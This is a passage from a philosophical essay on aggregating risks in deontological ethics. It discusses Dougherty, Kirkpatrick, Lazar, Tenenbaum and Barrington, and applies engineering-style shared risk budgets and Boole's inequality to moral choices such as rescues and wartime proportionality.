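Step 2 is the natural one to question. Derek Parfit wrote that people can usually ignore a very small chance, but not when they will take it a very large number of times. On that view, the rescuer may use the chancy antidote now and then, but not a billion times.

Suppose that you leave home on a Tuesday and wonder whether you left the gas on. Dougherty thinks your decision should depend only on that Tuesday's risk and the trouble of going back. If the total convenience of not going back over many weeks isn't worth the total risk, then no single convenience is worth its own risk. He thinks people often make the mistake of believing that they may take an independent risk like this just once, but not every week.

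This reply relies on the assumption that conveniences add up as risks do. That is easy to accept when one person enjoys all the conveniences. But a defender of Many-Few denies that small benefits to different people can add up to outweigh a death, so the reply is weaker in the antidotes case than in the gas case.

Dougherty also proposes that when a risky act affects only one person, whether it is permissible depends on its possible or actual effects on that person. He allows that one act can change the effects of another. In his example, a small lifeboat has a one in 100 million chance of sinking with one child aboard, and each extra child doubles the chance. If the highest acceptable risk is one in 30 million, a third child may not board, because the risk would rise to one in 25 million. The antidotes don't interact like this, since giving Smith a dose doesn't change the risk to Roberts.

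### Permission for each act and permission for all of them

Kirkpatrick (2017), in *Permissibility and the Aggregation of Risks*, objects that the argument confuses two claims. Let Gᵢ mean that the rescuer gives the chancy antidote to person i, and let May(…) mean that something is permissible. If she may give the antidote to one person, either of these might be supposed to follow:

May(G₁) and May(G₂) and … and May(Gₙ)

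May(G₁ and G₂ and … and Gₙ)

In the first, which Kirkpatrick calls the narrow reading, "may" applies to each dose. In the second, the wide reading, it applies to the whole series. Dougherty needs the wide reading, because only the whole series makes a death nearly certain.

The two readings match individual and joint chance constraints. Let Dᵢ be the event that person i dies, and suppose that conduct is permissible when its risk of causing a death is at most t. The narrow reading then requires

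P(Dᵢ) ≤ t for every person i,

and the wide reading requires

P(D₁ or D₂ or … or Dₙ) ≤ t.

If t is one in a million, every dose easily meets the individual limit. By Boole's inequality, the first 1,000 doses together also meet the joint limit. A billion doses exceed it, because their joint risk is 63%. So for a billion doses, the narrow claim is true under this limit and the wide claim is false.

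The match holds only if a limit on probability decides what is permissible. Huemer's finite weights set no such limit, and in this case the wide claim follows from the narrow one, because if the expected benefit of one dose outweighs its expected harm, the same is true of a billion doses.

A reviewer of Kirkpatrick's paper suggested another reason why doing two acts may be impermissible even if each is permissible alone. Two harmless acts might together break a promise that neither would break by itself.

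The promise works like Susan's two wires, because doing one of the acts makes the other wrong. The doses are harder to explain this way, because Dougherty's principle implies that each dose is permissible whatever the rescuer does for other patients. The principle covers only acts that affect one person, so it doesn't directly imply that the whole series is permissible. But if every dose is permissible regardless of the others, the series is permissible by Huemer's principle that two rights don't make a wrong.

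Someone who wants to keep both Many-Few and Risk Tolerance by this route must therefore either say that at some point the next dose stops being permissible, so that a patient's headache goes untreated because earlier patients were treated, or reject Huemer's principle and accept that the rescuer can do wrong over a lifetime without doing wrong on any particular day. Kirkpatrick has found a real gap between permission for each dose and permission for the series, but both closing it and leaving it open have drawbacks.

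### Knowing that someone will die and knowing who

Sayid Bnefsi (2021) thinks Kirkpatrick's distinction doesn't remove the inconsistency, and rejects step 5 instead. Bnefsi argues that making a death nearly certain is not morally the same as bringing it about, because the agent's knowledge differs. The rescuer who hands out billions of doses has statistical knowledge that some patients will die, while the rescuer who leaves Jones on the north island has individualised knowledge that Jones will die.

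Bnefsi also argues that step 5 has unacceptable implications. One possible example is a government that lets people drive to the shops for popcorn, which makes it nearly certain that somebody will die on the way. If step 5 is true and the government may do this, it may also let a particular person die so that everyone else can have popcorn.

One of Dougherty's own cases counts against relying on this difference in knowledge. A billion people have swallowed the poison, and a roulette wheel will distribute the vials at random. The rescuer can make a billion vials that save lives but leave headaches, or 999,999,999 vials that save lives and cure the headaches too. With the second option exactly one person dies, and nobody can know beforehand who. Each person might even prefer this option, since it cures a headache at a one in a billion risk of death. Dougherty still thinks choosing it is plainly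 wrong, and no less wrong than if the rescuer knew the victim's name.

A defender of Bnefsi's view could reply that the missing vial makes the death certain, whereas repeated doses make it only nearly certain. But that small difference is a weak basis for the view, because enough doses can bring the chance of death as close to 100% as we like. The defender would also be abandoning the distinction between statistical and individualised knowledge, since the rescuer has only statistical knowledge in both cases.

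### Lazar's rule for who has a claim

In *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, Lazar tries to give deontologists a rule for deciding under uncertainty. He wants it to accommodate three claims: saving a life is more important than preventing any number of headaches; in a single choice, preventing enough headaches can be better than removing a small enough risk of death; and people may repeatedly choose to prevent the headaches, even though somebody will eventually die. Lazar writes that nobody had yet offered a principle that could accommodate all three.

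He starts from what people are obliged to give up to rescue someone. A person would be obliged to put up with a headache if that were the only way to save a stranger's life. She therefore has no claim to relief at the stranger's expense, and neither do a billion people like her. But nobody is obliged to give up their legs to save a stranger, so people who are about to lose their legs do have claims, and enough of those claims can outweigh a life.

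Extending this to uncertain cases is difficult. If the rule depends only on each person's own risk, the agent has to save one person from a 50% risk of death rather than any number of people from a risk of one in ten million, however many of them would die. If it depends only on the harms that could actually occur, preventing any number of headaches could not justify 100,000 separate one-in-100,000 risks of death, because they add up to one expected death. Lazar thinks the second rule would forbid many ordinary activities, including driving to the shops for popcorn.

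His final principle, Hybrid MSC II, uses both measures. (MSC stands for "maximise satisfaction of claims".) In outline, it works like this:

1. Measure what each person stands to lose by her own risk of harm.
2. Compare this with the harms on the other side, multiplying each by its probability and adding them up. Leave out any harm so minor that a person would have to suffer it to spare her that risk.
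3. She has a claim to protection unless she would have to accept her own risk in order to prevent those harms.
4. Set aside any group of claims that the harms on the other side outweigh.
5. Satisfy the weightiest claims that remain. If there are none, the agent may choose the option with the best expected well-being, giving extra weight where it is due, for instance to people who are worse off.

### A test with 9,000 repetitions

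In one of Lazar's cases, the agent can either protect one person from a one in 10,000 risk of death or treat a group whose members each have a 90% chance of a headache. He suggests that a person would have to accept that risk of death to prevent the nine million headaches expected in a group of ten million. He then repeats the choice 9,000 times, with new people each time.

| If the agent always treats the headaches | One choice | 9,000 choices |
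|---|---|---|
| Expected headaches prevented | 9 million | 81 billion |
| Expected deaths | 0.0001 | 0.9 |
| Chance of at least one death | 0.01% | about 59% |
| Does a person at risk of death have a claim? | no | no |
| Does a person at risk of a headache have a claim? | yes | no |

In the single choice, nobody has to accept a probable headache to remove a one in 10,000 risk of someone else's death. Only the people with headaches have claims, so the agent should treat them.

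Over 9,000 choices, the people with headaches lose their claims, because each would have to accept a headache to prevent 0.9 expected deaths. The people at risk of death don't gain claims, since each still faces a risk of only one in 10,000. With no claims on either side, the agent may choose by expected well-being. If 81 billion headaches are worse than 0.9 deaths, she may treat the headaches every time.

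The principle gives compatible answers for the single choice and the series because repetition multiplies the expected headaches and the expected deaths by the same number. It permits repeated small risks because it lets many headaches together outweigh a death whenever no individual faces a high risk. Life takes priority over headaches only for a person whose own risk is high.

Lazar accepts that if treating the headaches will certainly kill one person out of a billion, and nobody knows which one, then nobody has a claim and the agent may treat the headaches if that maximises expected well-being. Dougherty finds a very similar choice at the roulette wheel plainly wrong. If the agent learned the victim's name, she would have to save that person instead, so someone who wanted to treat the headaches would have a reason not to find out.

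He defends this by arguing that claims depend on what the agent knows or should know. He could probably prevent a murder in Brazil right now by phoning the right person, but he isn't failing in a duty of rescue, because he has no idea whom to phone. This example supports the part of his view that someone who can't tell how to help has no duty to do so. But the agent with the headache treatment knows she can prevent the death by withholding the treatment.

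The repeated case is harder if the same person faces all 9,000 risks. In any single round his risk of death is one in 10,000, so the agent should treat the headaches. Over the whole series his risk is about 59%. A person would have to accept a headache to spare him a risk that large, so the headaches no longer count against his claim, and the agent has to protect him. What the agent should do in each round, considered alone, therefore conflicts with what the agent should do over the series. Huemer found the same conflict with a defendant who faces two charges, and a principle based on each person's risk seems unable to avoid it.

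Lazar writes that philosophers need a theory of dynamic choice to explain how the permissibility of single acts bears on the permissibility of a series. He raises the point mainly for people who reject his verdict about the unknown victim. They could judge by actual harms and argue that a series of acts is permissible even with a high risk of killing someone, although a single act with that risk is not. He thinks this would be hard to defend. But his own principle also needs such a theory if the risks keep falling on the same person.

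### After the trolley has looped

Dougherty's gas example implies that past risks have no bearing on the next decision. This is easiest to accept when the earlier risks did no harm. *Anton's Game* (Lazar 2016) considers choices that the agent may face again after someone has died. Anton will kill a victim if the agent refuses to flip a coin. The University of Oxford lecture *Uehiro Seminar Ethics and Expectations Part II* uses a trolley instead.

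If the agent pulls a lever, the trolley goes down one of two tracks, STOP or LOOP, with probabilities that a villain has set. On STOP, it kills anyone at the end of the line and then stops. On LOOP, it kills anyone on the track and returns to the junction, where the agent has to choose again. Meanwhile, the villain ties new victims to the track, the same number as before according to the Uehiro Centre's summary.

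Suppose that five people will die unless the agent pulls the lever. There is one person on LOOP and nobody on STOP, and each track has a 50% chance. If the agent keeps pulling until the trolley stops, the expected number of deaths is

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

Suppose also that saving five people justifies causing at most one expected death. The agent may then pull the lever. She does, the trolley takes LOOP, and one person dies. Everything else is now as it was at the start.

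On one view, she has a fixed budget of one death and has used it up, so she must not pull again, and the five die as well. Lazar attributes this kind of "proportionality budget" to Cécile Fabre and Darrel Moellendorf, who write about when to end a war. In the coin game it would forbid a second flip if the first came up tails, and he rejects it as "surely too severe".

The numbers support him. The fixed budget gives three expected deaths, from a 50% chance that nobody dies and a 50% chance that six people do, while pulling until the trolley stops gives only one. The agent also knew from the start that the trolley might loop several times, so her estimate of one expected death already included a one in four chance of at least two deaths and a one in 1,024 chance of at least ten.

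Rejecting the fixed budget still leaves several ways to treat past deaths. Uzan (2020), in *Moral Sunk Costs in War and Self-Defence*, sorts the views into four camps called Quota, Discount, Prospect and Addition. If the original limit is B deaths and L people have already died, the number still allowed is

B − xL,

where x sets how much the past deaths count. Quota is the fixed budget, with x = 1. Discount counts past deaths in part, with x between 0 and 1. Prospect ignores them, with x = 0. Addition lets them increase the allowance, so x is negative. Jeff McMahan, according to Lazar, generally favours considering only what lies ahead, but tentatively defends the idea that past deaths can give a reason to continue if the victims would otherwise have died in vain.

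The strongest objection to ignoring past deaths is that the total then has no limit. *Moral Sunk Costs* (2018) describes someone who has done only harm so far, but now believes they can succeed by doing further harm that is below the original limit. Suppose a war's aim justifies 1,000 deaths. After 1,000 deaths and no progress, the commander expects to win after another 900. Under Prospect he may continue. If those 900 also die for nothing and he makes the same forecast again, he may continue again. Each decision meets the limit of 1,000, but the war could kill any number of people. The vehicle that restarted with a full risk budget after every step had the same fault.

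Moellendorf (2023), in *Two Conceptions of the Proportionality Budget for Jus Ex Bello*, still defends a budget. On the version he describes as more restrictive, the limit must follow from a principle that leaders could justify to the war's potential victims. He argues that this version permits less harm, both at the start of the war and when leaders consider whether to continue it. Potential victims could reasonably object to a rule that renews the permission to kill them after each failure.

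This objection is stronger against the commander than against the agent at the lever, because the agent's plan allowed for repeated loops, while the commander's original forecast left out the later rounds of fighting. Past deaths can also matter as evidence, even if they don't use up a budget. A commander who has twice wrongly expected to win with the loss of 900 lives has good reason to distrust his third forecast. Similarly, with fair odds at the lever, seven loops in a row would occur only once in 128 games, so after seven deaths the agent should suspect that the villain lied about the probabilities.

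## Applying a plan-wide risk budget to moral choices

An agent who wants to keep the chance of killing any innocent person below 5% has much the same problem as a passenger who wants to limit the risk of a whole flight. Both have a joint limit to divide among several steps. The agent could use the engineers' method if every term in it had a moral counterpart.

| Engineering term | Moral counterpart | Match |
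|---|---|---|
| Violation | A wrongful act, such as killing an innocent bystander | Exact, once a moral theory has defined the wrong |
| Boole's inequality | The same inequality | Exact |
| Probability of a violation | How likely the act is to be wrongful, on the agent's evidence | Assumes that the evidence supports a number |
| Risk budget Δ | The moral threshold t | Same formula, but assumes that t applies to a series of acts |
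| Step | One act | Assumes a correct way to count acts |
| Horizon, or the stretch of time a plan covers | A project or a whole life | Assumes that one of these is the right choice |
| Cost | The good that the agent forgoes | Assumes that different goods fit on one scale |

The mathematics also applies to moral choices because Boole's inequality holds for events of any kind. A moral agent needs a theory to fill in the other rows, whereas an engineer can usually fill them in easily because the flight has a fixed end, the computer plans in fixed time steps, and the passenger chooses the limit.

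### Five rescues under three rules

Suppose five groups of 12, 9, 6, 4 and 3 people are in danger, and an agent could save all of them. Each rescue carries an independent 2% risk of wrongly killing a bystander, and the threshold t is 5%.

| Rule | Rescues it permits | People saved | Chance of at least one wrongful killing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 5% limit on each act | all five | 34 | 9.6% |
| A 5% budget in equal shares | none | 0 | 0% |
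| A shared 5% budget | any two | up to 21 | 3.96% |

If the limit applies to each act separately, all five rescues are allowed, but their joint risk is 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6%. If the 5% budget is instead split equally, each rescue is allowed only a 1% risk, so the agent must let all 34 people die and leave the whole budget unused. A shared budget covers any two rescues, whose risks add up to 4%. It doesn't cover three, because even without the double counting that comes from adding risks, their exact joint risk is 5.88%. Saving the groups of 12 and 9 does the most good within the budget.

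Iterative risk allocation would not find this plan, because it starts with equal shares, under which the agent attempts nothing and no limit binds.

The best plan may leave out the largest group. If saving the 12 people carried a 4% risk, the agent could not combine that rescue with any other. Saving the groups of 9 and 6 would use the same 4% and save three more people.

Since each rescue is all or nothing, about one percentage point of the budget stays unused in the original example. The agent could use it by drawing lots, as in the Mars example, with a 54% chance of attempting a third rescue. But if the draw selects the third rescue, the agent carries out a plan with a risk of 5.88%.

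The agent can also find the best two rescues by assigning a penalty to risk, as the Mars planner did. If a wrongful killing counts as 400 lives, a 2% risk of one counts as 8, so only the groups of 12 and 9 are large enough to justify the risk. Any penalty between 300 and 450 lives gives the same result. The penalty resembles Huemer's finite weight for a constraint, but it depends on the available options, as the Mars planner's did, and not on how bad a violation would be. If Huemer's weight were 100 lives, each risk would count as two lives, and the agent could attempt all five rescues.

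### What the shared budget settles

Under the shared budget, the agent may attempt a given rescue only if they attempt at most one of the others. Whether each rescue is permissible therefore depends on what else the agent does. Huemer's principle that two rights don't make a wrong applies only to acts that are permissible whatever else the agent does, so the budget doesn't violate it.

The number of movements the agent makes also doesn't affect what the budget permits. Three rescues have a joint risk of 5.88% whether the agent carries them out one by one or by pressing a single button, and the budget forbids them either way. A defender of thresholds therefore no longer has to explain why imposing the same risk with one bullet is worse than imposing it with two.

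The drawback is that the group of six dies because the agent has saved two other groups. The order in which emergencies arise can make this worse. Suppose the agent first comes across the groups of three and four and saves both without harming anyone. The agent then has about 1.08% left, according to the formula for a vehicle's remaining budget. This is too little for another rescue, so the agent must abandon the group of 12. An agent who expected larger emergencies could have kept some of the budget in reserve at the start, but then four people might die because of a wrong forecast.

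### Which acts the budget covers

The choice of horizon greatly affects both the number of people saved and the risk of a wrongful killing. Suppose the same five emergencies arise every year for 40 years. A lifetime budget allows two rescues out of 200, which would save 24 people at most. A budget renewed every year allows 80 rescues, which would save 840 people, but the chance of at least one wrongful killing is about 80%. Huemer's objection to a joint limit on trials applies to the lifetime budget, while the annual budget has the same fault as the vehicle that kept restarting with a full budget.

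Lee-Stronach discusses a similar problem for the rule that caps the value of doing good. A donor gives $1,000 to a charity that cures headaches, because the only alternative is a charity with a 1% chance of saving a life. The donor then receives another $1,000. The donor should cure headaches again if the earlier cures don't count, but should try to save the life if they do, because curing more headaches would then add almost nothing.

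Neither answer works as a general rule. If the count restarts with every choice, giving $1,000 in instalments has more moral value than giving it all at once, even though both cure the same headaches. If the count never restarts, a good deed from decades ago can change what the donor should do today. Lee-Stronach tentatively suggests that the count should continue as long as the same person's more serious claim goes unmet, and restart when the claim belongs to someone else. Applying this rule to the rescues would give each bystander a budget but leave the agent's total risk unlimited.

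Tenenbaum instead considers what the agent is undertaking. He imagines an employee who brings a dog to work, although one unknown colleague has a serious allergy. The dog could harm this colleague only if a lift broke down and trapped them together for a long time. An employee who uses the lift just to reach a desk may take that risk. But if the employee becomes the lift operator and brings the dog every day, the risk is no longer trivial. After an accident, the ordinary employee could call it a tragic coincidence, but the operator should have foreseen it.

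Tenenbaum makes the same point about cycling in traffic. Suppose each ride carries a 1 in 50,000 risk of a major accident. Cycling to one concert is reasonable, but 4,600 rides over ten years of commuting carry a combined risk of nearly 9%, and a person may sensibly decide against commuting by bike. Dougherty would call this a mistake if each ride is worth its own risk. Tenenbaum thinks a person can have a long-term aim of avoiding serious danger without having to apply it to every ride.

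Tenenbaum's solution differs from a shared budget because he accepts that a series of acts can be wrong while each act in it is permissible, even if the agent performs them all. He rejects the principle about two rights that the budget preserves. This means he doesn't have to find the lift journey on which the dog becomes unacceptable. But his solution gives the operator no clear answer on any given morning, although he insists that someone who knows about the series can't simply ignore it.

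He doesn't think that spreading a risk over several acts always matters. If someone fires a six-chamber gun loaded with four bullets at a person, the chance that a bullet fires is 67%. Firing six such guns once each, with one bullet in each, carries almost the same chance and is just as wrong. By contrast, he regards setting up a system of criminal justice as a different kind of act from holding a trial. These examples are persuasive, but they don't give a general test for whether five rescues are one project or five.

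If the budget is divided equally among acts, the result can also depend on how the agent counts them. Suppose the agent describes one of the five rescues as three acts, such as driving to the scene, breaking down a door and carrying people out, each with a third of the risk. The plan now has seven acts, and each gets 0.71% of the budget. Each part of the divided rescue carries about 0.67%, so that rescue becomes permissible, but the other four do not. A separate limit on each act has the same weakness, since an agent could divide a 6% risk into two risks of 3%. A shared budget avoids this problem because it limits only the total risk.

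Someone has to choose the level of the budget. Raising it from 5% to 6% would allow a third rescue, saving six more people and adding 0.02 expected wrongful killings. Whether to accept that change is a moral question, which the calculation can't settle. The aircraft passenger who sets a limit is largely accepting a risk to himself, while the rescuer who sets one is mainly imposing a risk on bystanders, who may never have agreed to it.

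### Unequal risks to bystanders

Optimising the budget can concentrate the risk on a few people. If each rescue endangers a different bystander, saving the groups of 12 and 9 puts a 2% risk on two bystanders and none on the other three. Those two bystanders gain nothing from the rescues and are in danger only because more people need help near them.

One defence is that the size of the benefit affects which risks are acceptable. Tenenbaum gives the example of a theory that permits trivial risks for small goods but permits endangering someone's life only for a very significant good. But saving even three people might justify a 2% risk. The size of the group matters here because the budget can't cover every rescue, and the bystanders near the larger groups bear the consequences.

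The agent could equalise the risks by choosing two rescues at random. Each bystander would then face a 0.8% risk before the draw. The expected number of wrongful killings would still be 0.04, but the agent would save only 13.6 people on average instead of 21. Losing more than seven lives on average is a large loss to accept for removing risk differences of two percentage points or less, so the case for choosing by benefit seems stronger when every bystander faces at most one rescue.

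The case is weaker if the same person bears the risk repeatedly. Suppose Ana lives next to both of the largest groups, and the other rescues endanger other people. A limit of 2% per person would let the agent save the group of 12, but the second rescue would have to be somewhere else.

| Way of dividing the 5% budget | Groups saved | People saved | Ana's risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | none | 0 | 0% | 0% |
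| Shares chosen by benefit | 12 and 9 | 21 | 3.96% | 3.96% |
| The same, with a 2% cap for each person | 12 and 6 | 18 | 2% | 3.96% |

The cap means three fewer people survive, and it moves half of the risk from Ana to another bystander without reducing the total. Whether the cap is worth it depends on how much the distribution of risk matters in a moral theory. Lee-Stronach describes an official considering a higher speed limit. The official could ask only whether somebody will be in greater danger, or also ask whether the danger falls mainly on one group, such as children at weekends. He thinks fairness often supports the second approach, while the first may be enough for a risk that everyone shares equally, such as a nuclear disaster.

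A cap on each person's risk can't replace the joint limit. In one of Tenenbaum's cases, driving to a shop for running shoes would release a virus that is almost certain to kill one person somewhere in the world. Each person's risk is only about one in seven billion, but the trip is plainly wrong. A joint limit forbids the trip, and it also forbids destroying a random city in Huemer's War Options. However, neither the cap nor the joint limit restricts how many people die in a single accident.

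### An objection to multiplying values by probabilities

Tenenbaum also questions whether a deontologist should build a theory out of probabilities at all. He criticizes what he calls the multiplicative model, in which the rightness of an act depends on multiplying the values of various possibilities by their probabilities. Huemer's finite weights fit this model, as do thresholds that vary with the seriousness of the duty. Tenenbaum regards a single threshold for every duty as a trivial version of it.

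Tenenbaum accepts that probability matters. A driver taking food to a famine may cross farmland at harvest time, when children are almost certainly not there, but not during the school holidays, when they could be running about out of sight. He thinks this shows only that a higher risk can make an act wrong.

A person who wants to produce as much of some value as possible has an obvious reason to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability. But suppose lying is wrong because it expresses disrespect. A deontologist who forbids it isn't trying to reduce the total amount of disrespect in the world, and an act with a 10% chance of being a lie isn't obviously a tenth as disrespectful as a lie.

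Tenenbaum thinks that moral rules apply to intentional acts, and that what people know affects which acts they can perform. A host who must not serve meat to a vegetarian has to find out what the guest eats. A husband who can't remember what he promised his wife can't intentionally keep the promise. He could buy yoghurt because that is most likely what he promised, but buying it for that reason is a different act. On this view, killing someone, endangering someone and imposing a trivial risk are also different kinds of act. Tenenbaum says he shoots so badly that a man might be more likely to die as a passenger in his car than as his target at ten metres, but only the shooting would count as endangering him.

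The vague boundaries between these kinds of act create a problem for any exact limit. Suppose it would be wrong to shoot at an attacker because a bystander is running towards the line of fire. Aiming a millimetre further away lowers the risk slightly, but doesn't seem to make the shot permissible. The shared budget implies that equally small changes can sometimes make an act permissible. The agent could attempt three rescues if each had a risk of 1.69%, but not if each had a risk of 1.70%.

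The best reply is Lazar's, in *Duty and Doubt*. He agrees that deontologists can't justify multiplying by pointing to good long-run results. But anyone making a risky choice has to consider both what is at stake and how likely it is, and he argues that nothing in deontology rules out weighting a reason by its probability. The numbers can measure the strength of the reasons for and against an act, including reasons that apply with special force to one person, such as a parent's reason to save their own child.

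This also gives deontologists a way to include disrespect. Lazar thinks that killing an innocent person in war is a worse wrong the more likely the victim was to be innocent when the soldier fired, because taking a greater risk shows less respect. He would include this disrespect in the strength of the reason and leave the probability unchanged. The strength of the reason could presumably also reflect the difference between driving a man home and shooting at him. Lazar claims only that using probabilities is defensible, and doesn't settle whether they are a better guide than beliefs. The abstract of *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (2019) goes further and claims that even absolutism can answer its critics with orthodox expected utility theory.

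A shared budget needs less than this. The agent adds up the probabilities of wrongful killing and compares the good done by the plans that stay within the budget, without multiplying the wrongness of a killing by anything. The objection about vague boundaries still applies. A defender could treat 5% as a practical line within a vague region, like a speed limit, but would then have to give up the claim that every plan just above it is really wrong.

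### Excluding risky plans instead of ignoring small risks

Some absolutists instead tell the agent to ignore any possibility whose probability falls below a threshold. Barrington describes two military commanders, Boris and Doris, who may ignore possibilities below 0.3%. Each wants to test a missile that has a 0.4% chance of malfunctioning. If Boris's missile malfunctions, it will hit a building with 100 civilians inside, so he must not test it. If Doris's malfunctions, it will hit one of two buildings, containing 99 and 101 civilians, and each has a 0.2% chance of being hit. She may ignore both possibilities and run the test, although the expected number of deaths is the same.

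This is the same gap between individual and joint limits, with possible outcomes in place of steps. A limit on the chance of killing anybody would treat the two commanders alike. Lazar makes a similar objection with the example of a firefighter who may ignore any possibility with a probability below 1%. The firefighter could divide a dangerous change in the weather into many combinations of wind and temperature, each unlikely enough to ignore.

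Barrington's other objections don't depend on dividing up the outcomes:

- A doctor who ignores risks below one in 500,000 has no reason to prefer a vaccine with a one in 100 million chance of killing the patient to one with a one in a million chance.
- A driver who ignores the small chance of hitting someone would be equally willing to drive a car that would set off the world's nuclear weapons in a crash.
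- A man who ignores a 1 in 365 chance that his housemate is at home would refuse a bet that costs one cent and pays $1 billion if the housemate is there.

The shared budget doesn't set any probability to zero, so it gives no reason to refuse the bet. But it can make an agent careless about small differences in risk. Suppose only the groups of 12 and 9 need rescuing, and the agent can reach the first by a route with a 2% risk or one with a 0.1% risk. Both routes keep the plan within 5%, so the budget gives no reason to take the safer one. If the group of six were also in danger, the safer route would leave enough of the budget for a third rescue. But the agent should care about the bystander's safety even when it has no other use for the budget it would save.

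Barrington suggests excluding acts that are too risky instead of ignoring unlikely outcomes. In the resulting theory, Filtered Maximization, the agent first rules out every act whose expected violation of duty is too large, and then chooses the remaining act with the highest expected value, which still includes the harm the act might do. In one example, a killing has a value of −10 million and the cut-off is −1,000, so an act may carry at most a one in 10,000 risk of killing one person. The theory rules out the car connected to the nuclear weapons even if the chance of a crash is only one in a million, because the expected number of deaths is 8,000.

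This is the best answer to the objections about ignoring small risks, but Barrington applies the filter to one act at a time. A cut-off of −500,000 would match the 5% threshold for the rescues. Each rescue scores −200,000 and passes, but an act combining all five would score −1,000,000 and fail, so the conflict over the two skiers arises again.

Applying the filter to whole plans removes the conflict. The filter then limits the expected number of wrongful killings to 0.05, the same limit engineers get from Boole's inequality when each violation kills one person. It also limits accidents that could kill many people at once. In the second stage, the agent would choose the route less likely to kill the bystander, because both routes do the same amount of good.

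Barrington leaves open what an agent should do if every option fails the filter. This is likely to happen once an agent has used up a lifetime budget, because hardly any act is free of risk. An engineer can cancel a flight if the planner finds no route within the limit, but the agent still has to act. They could choose the least risky option, though from then on they would be living under something close to Zero Risk Tolerance.
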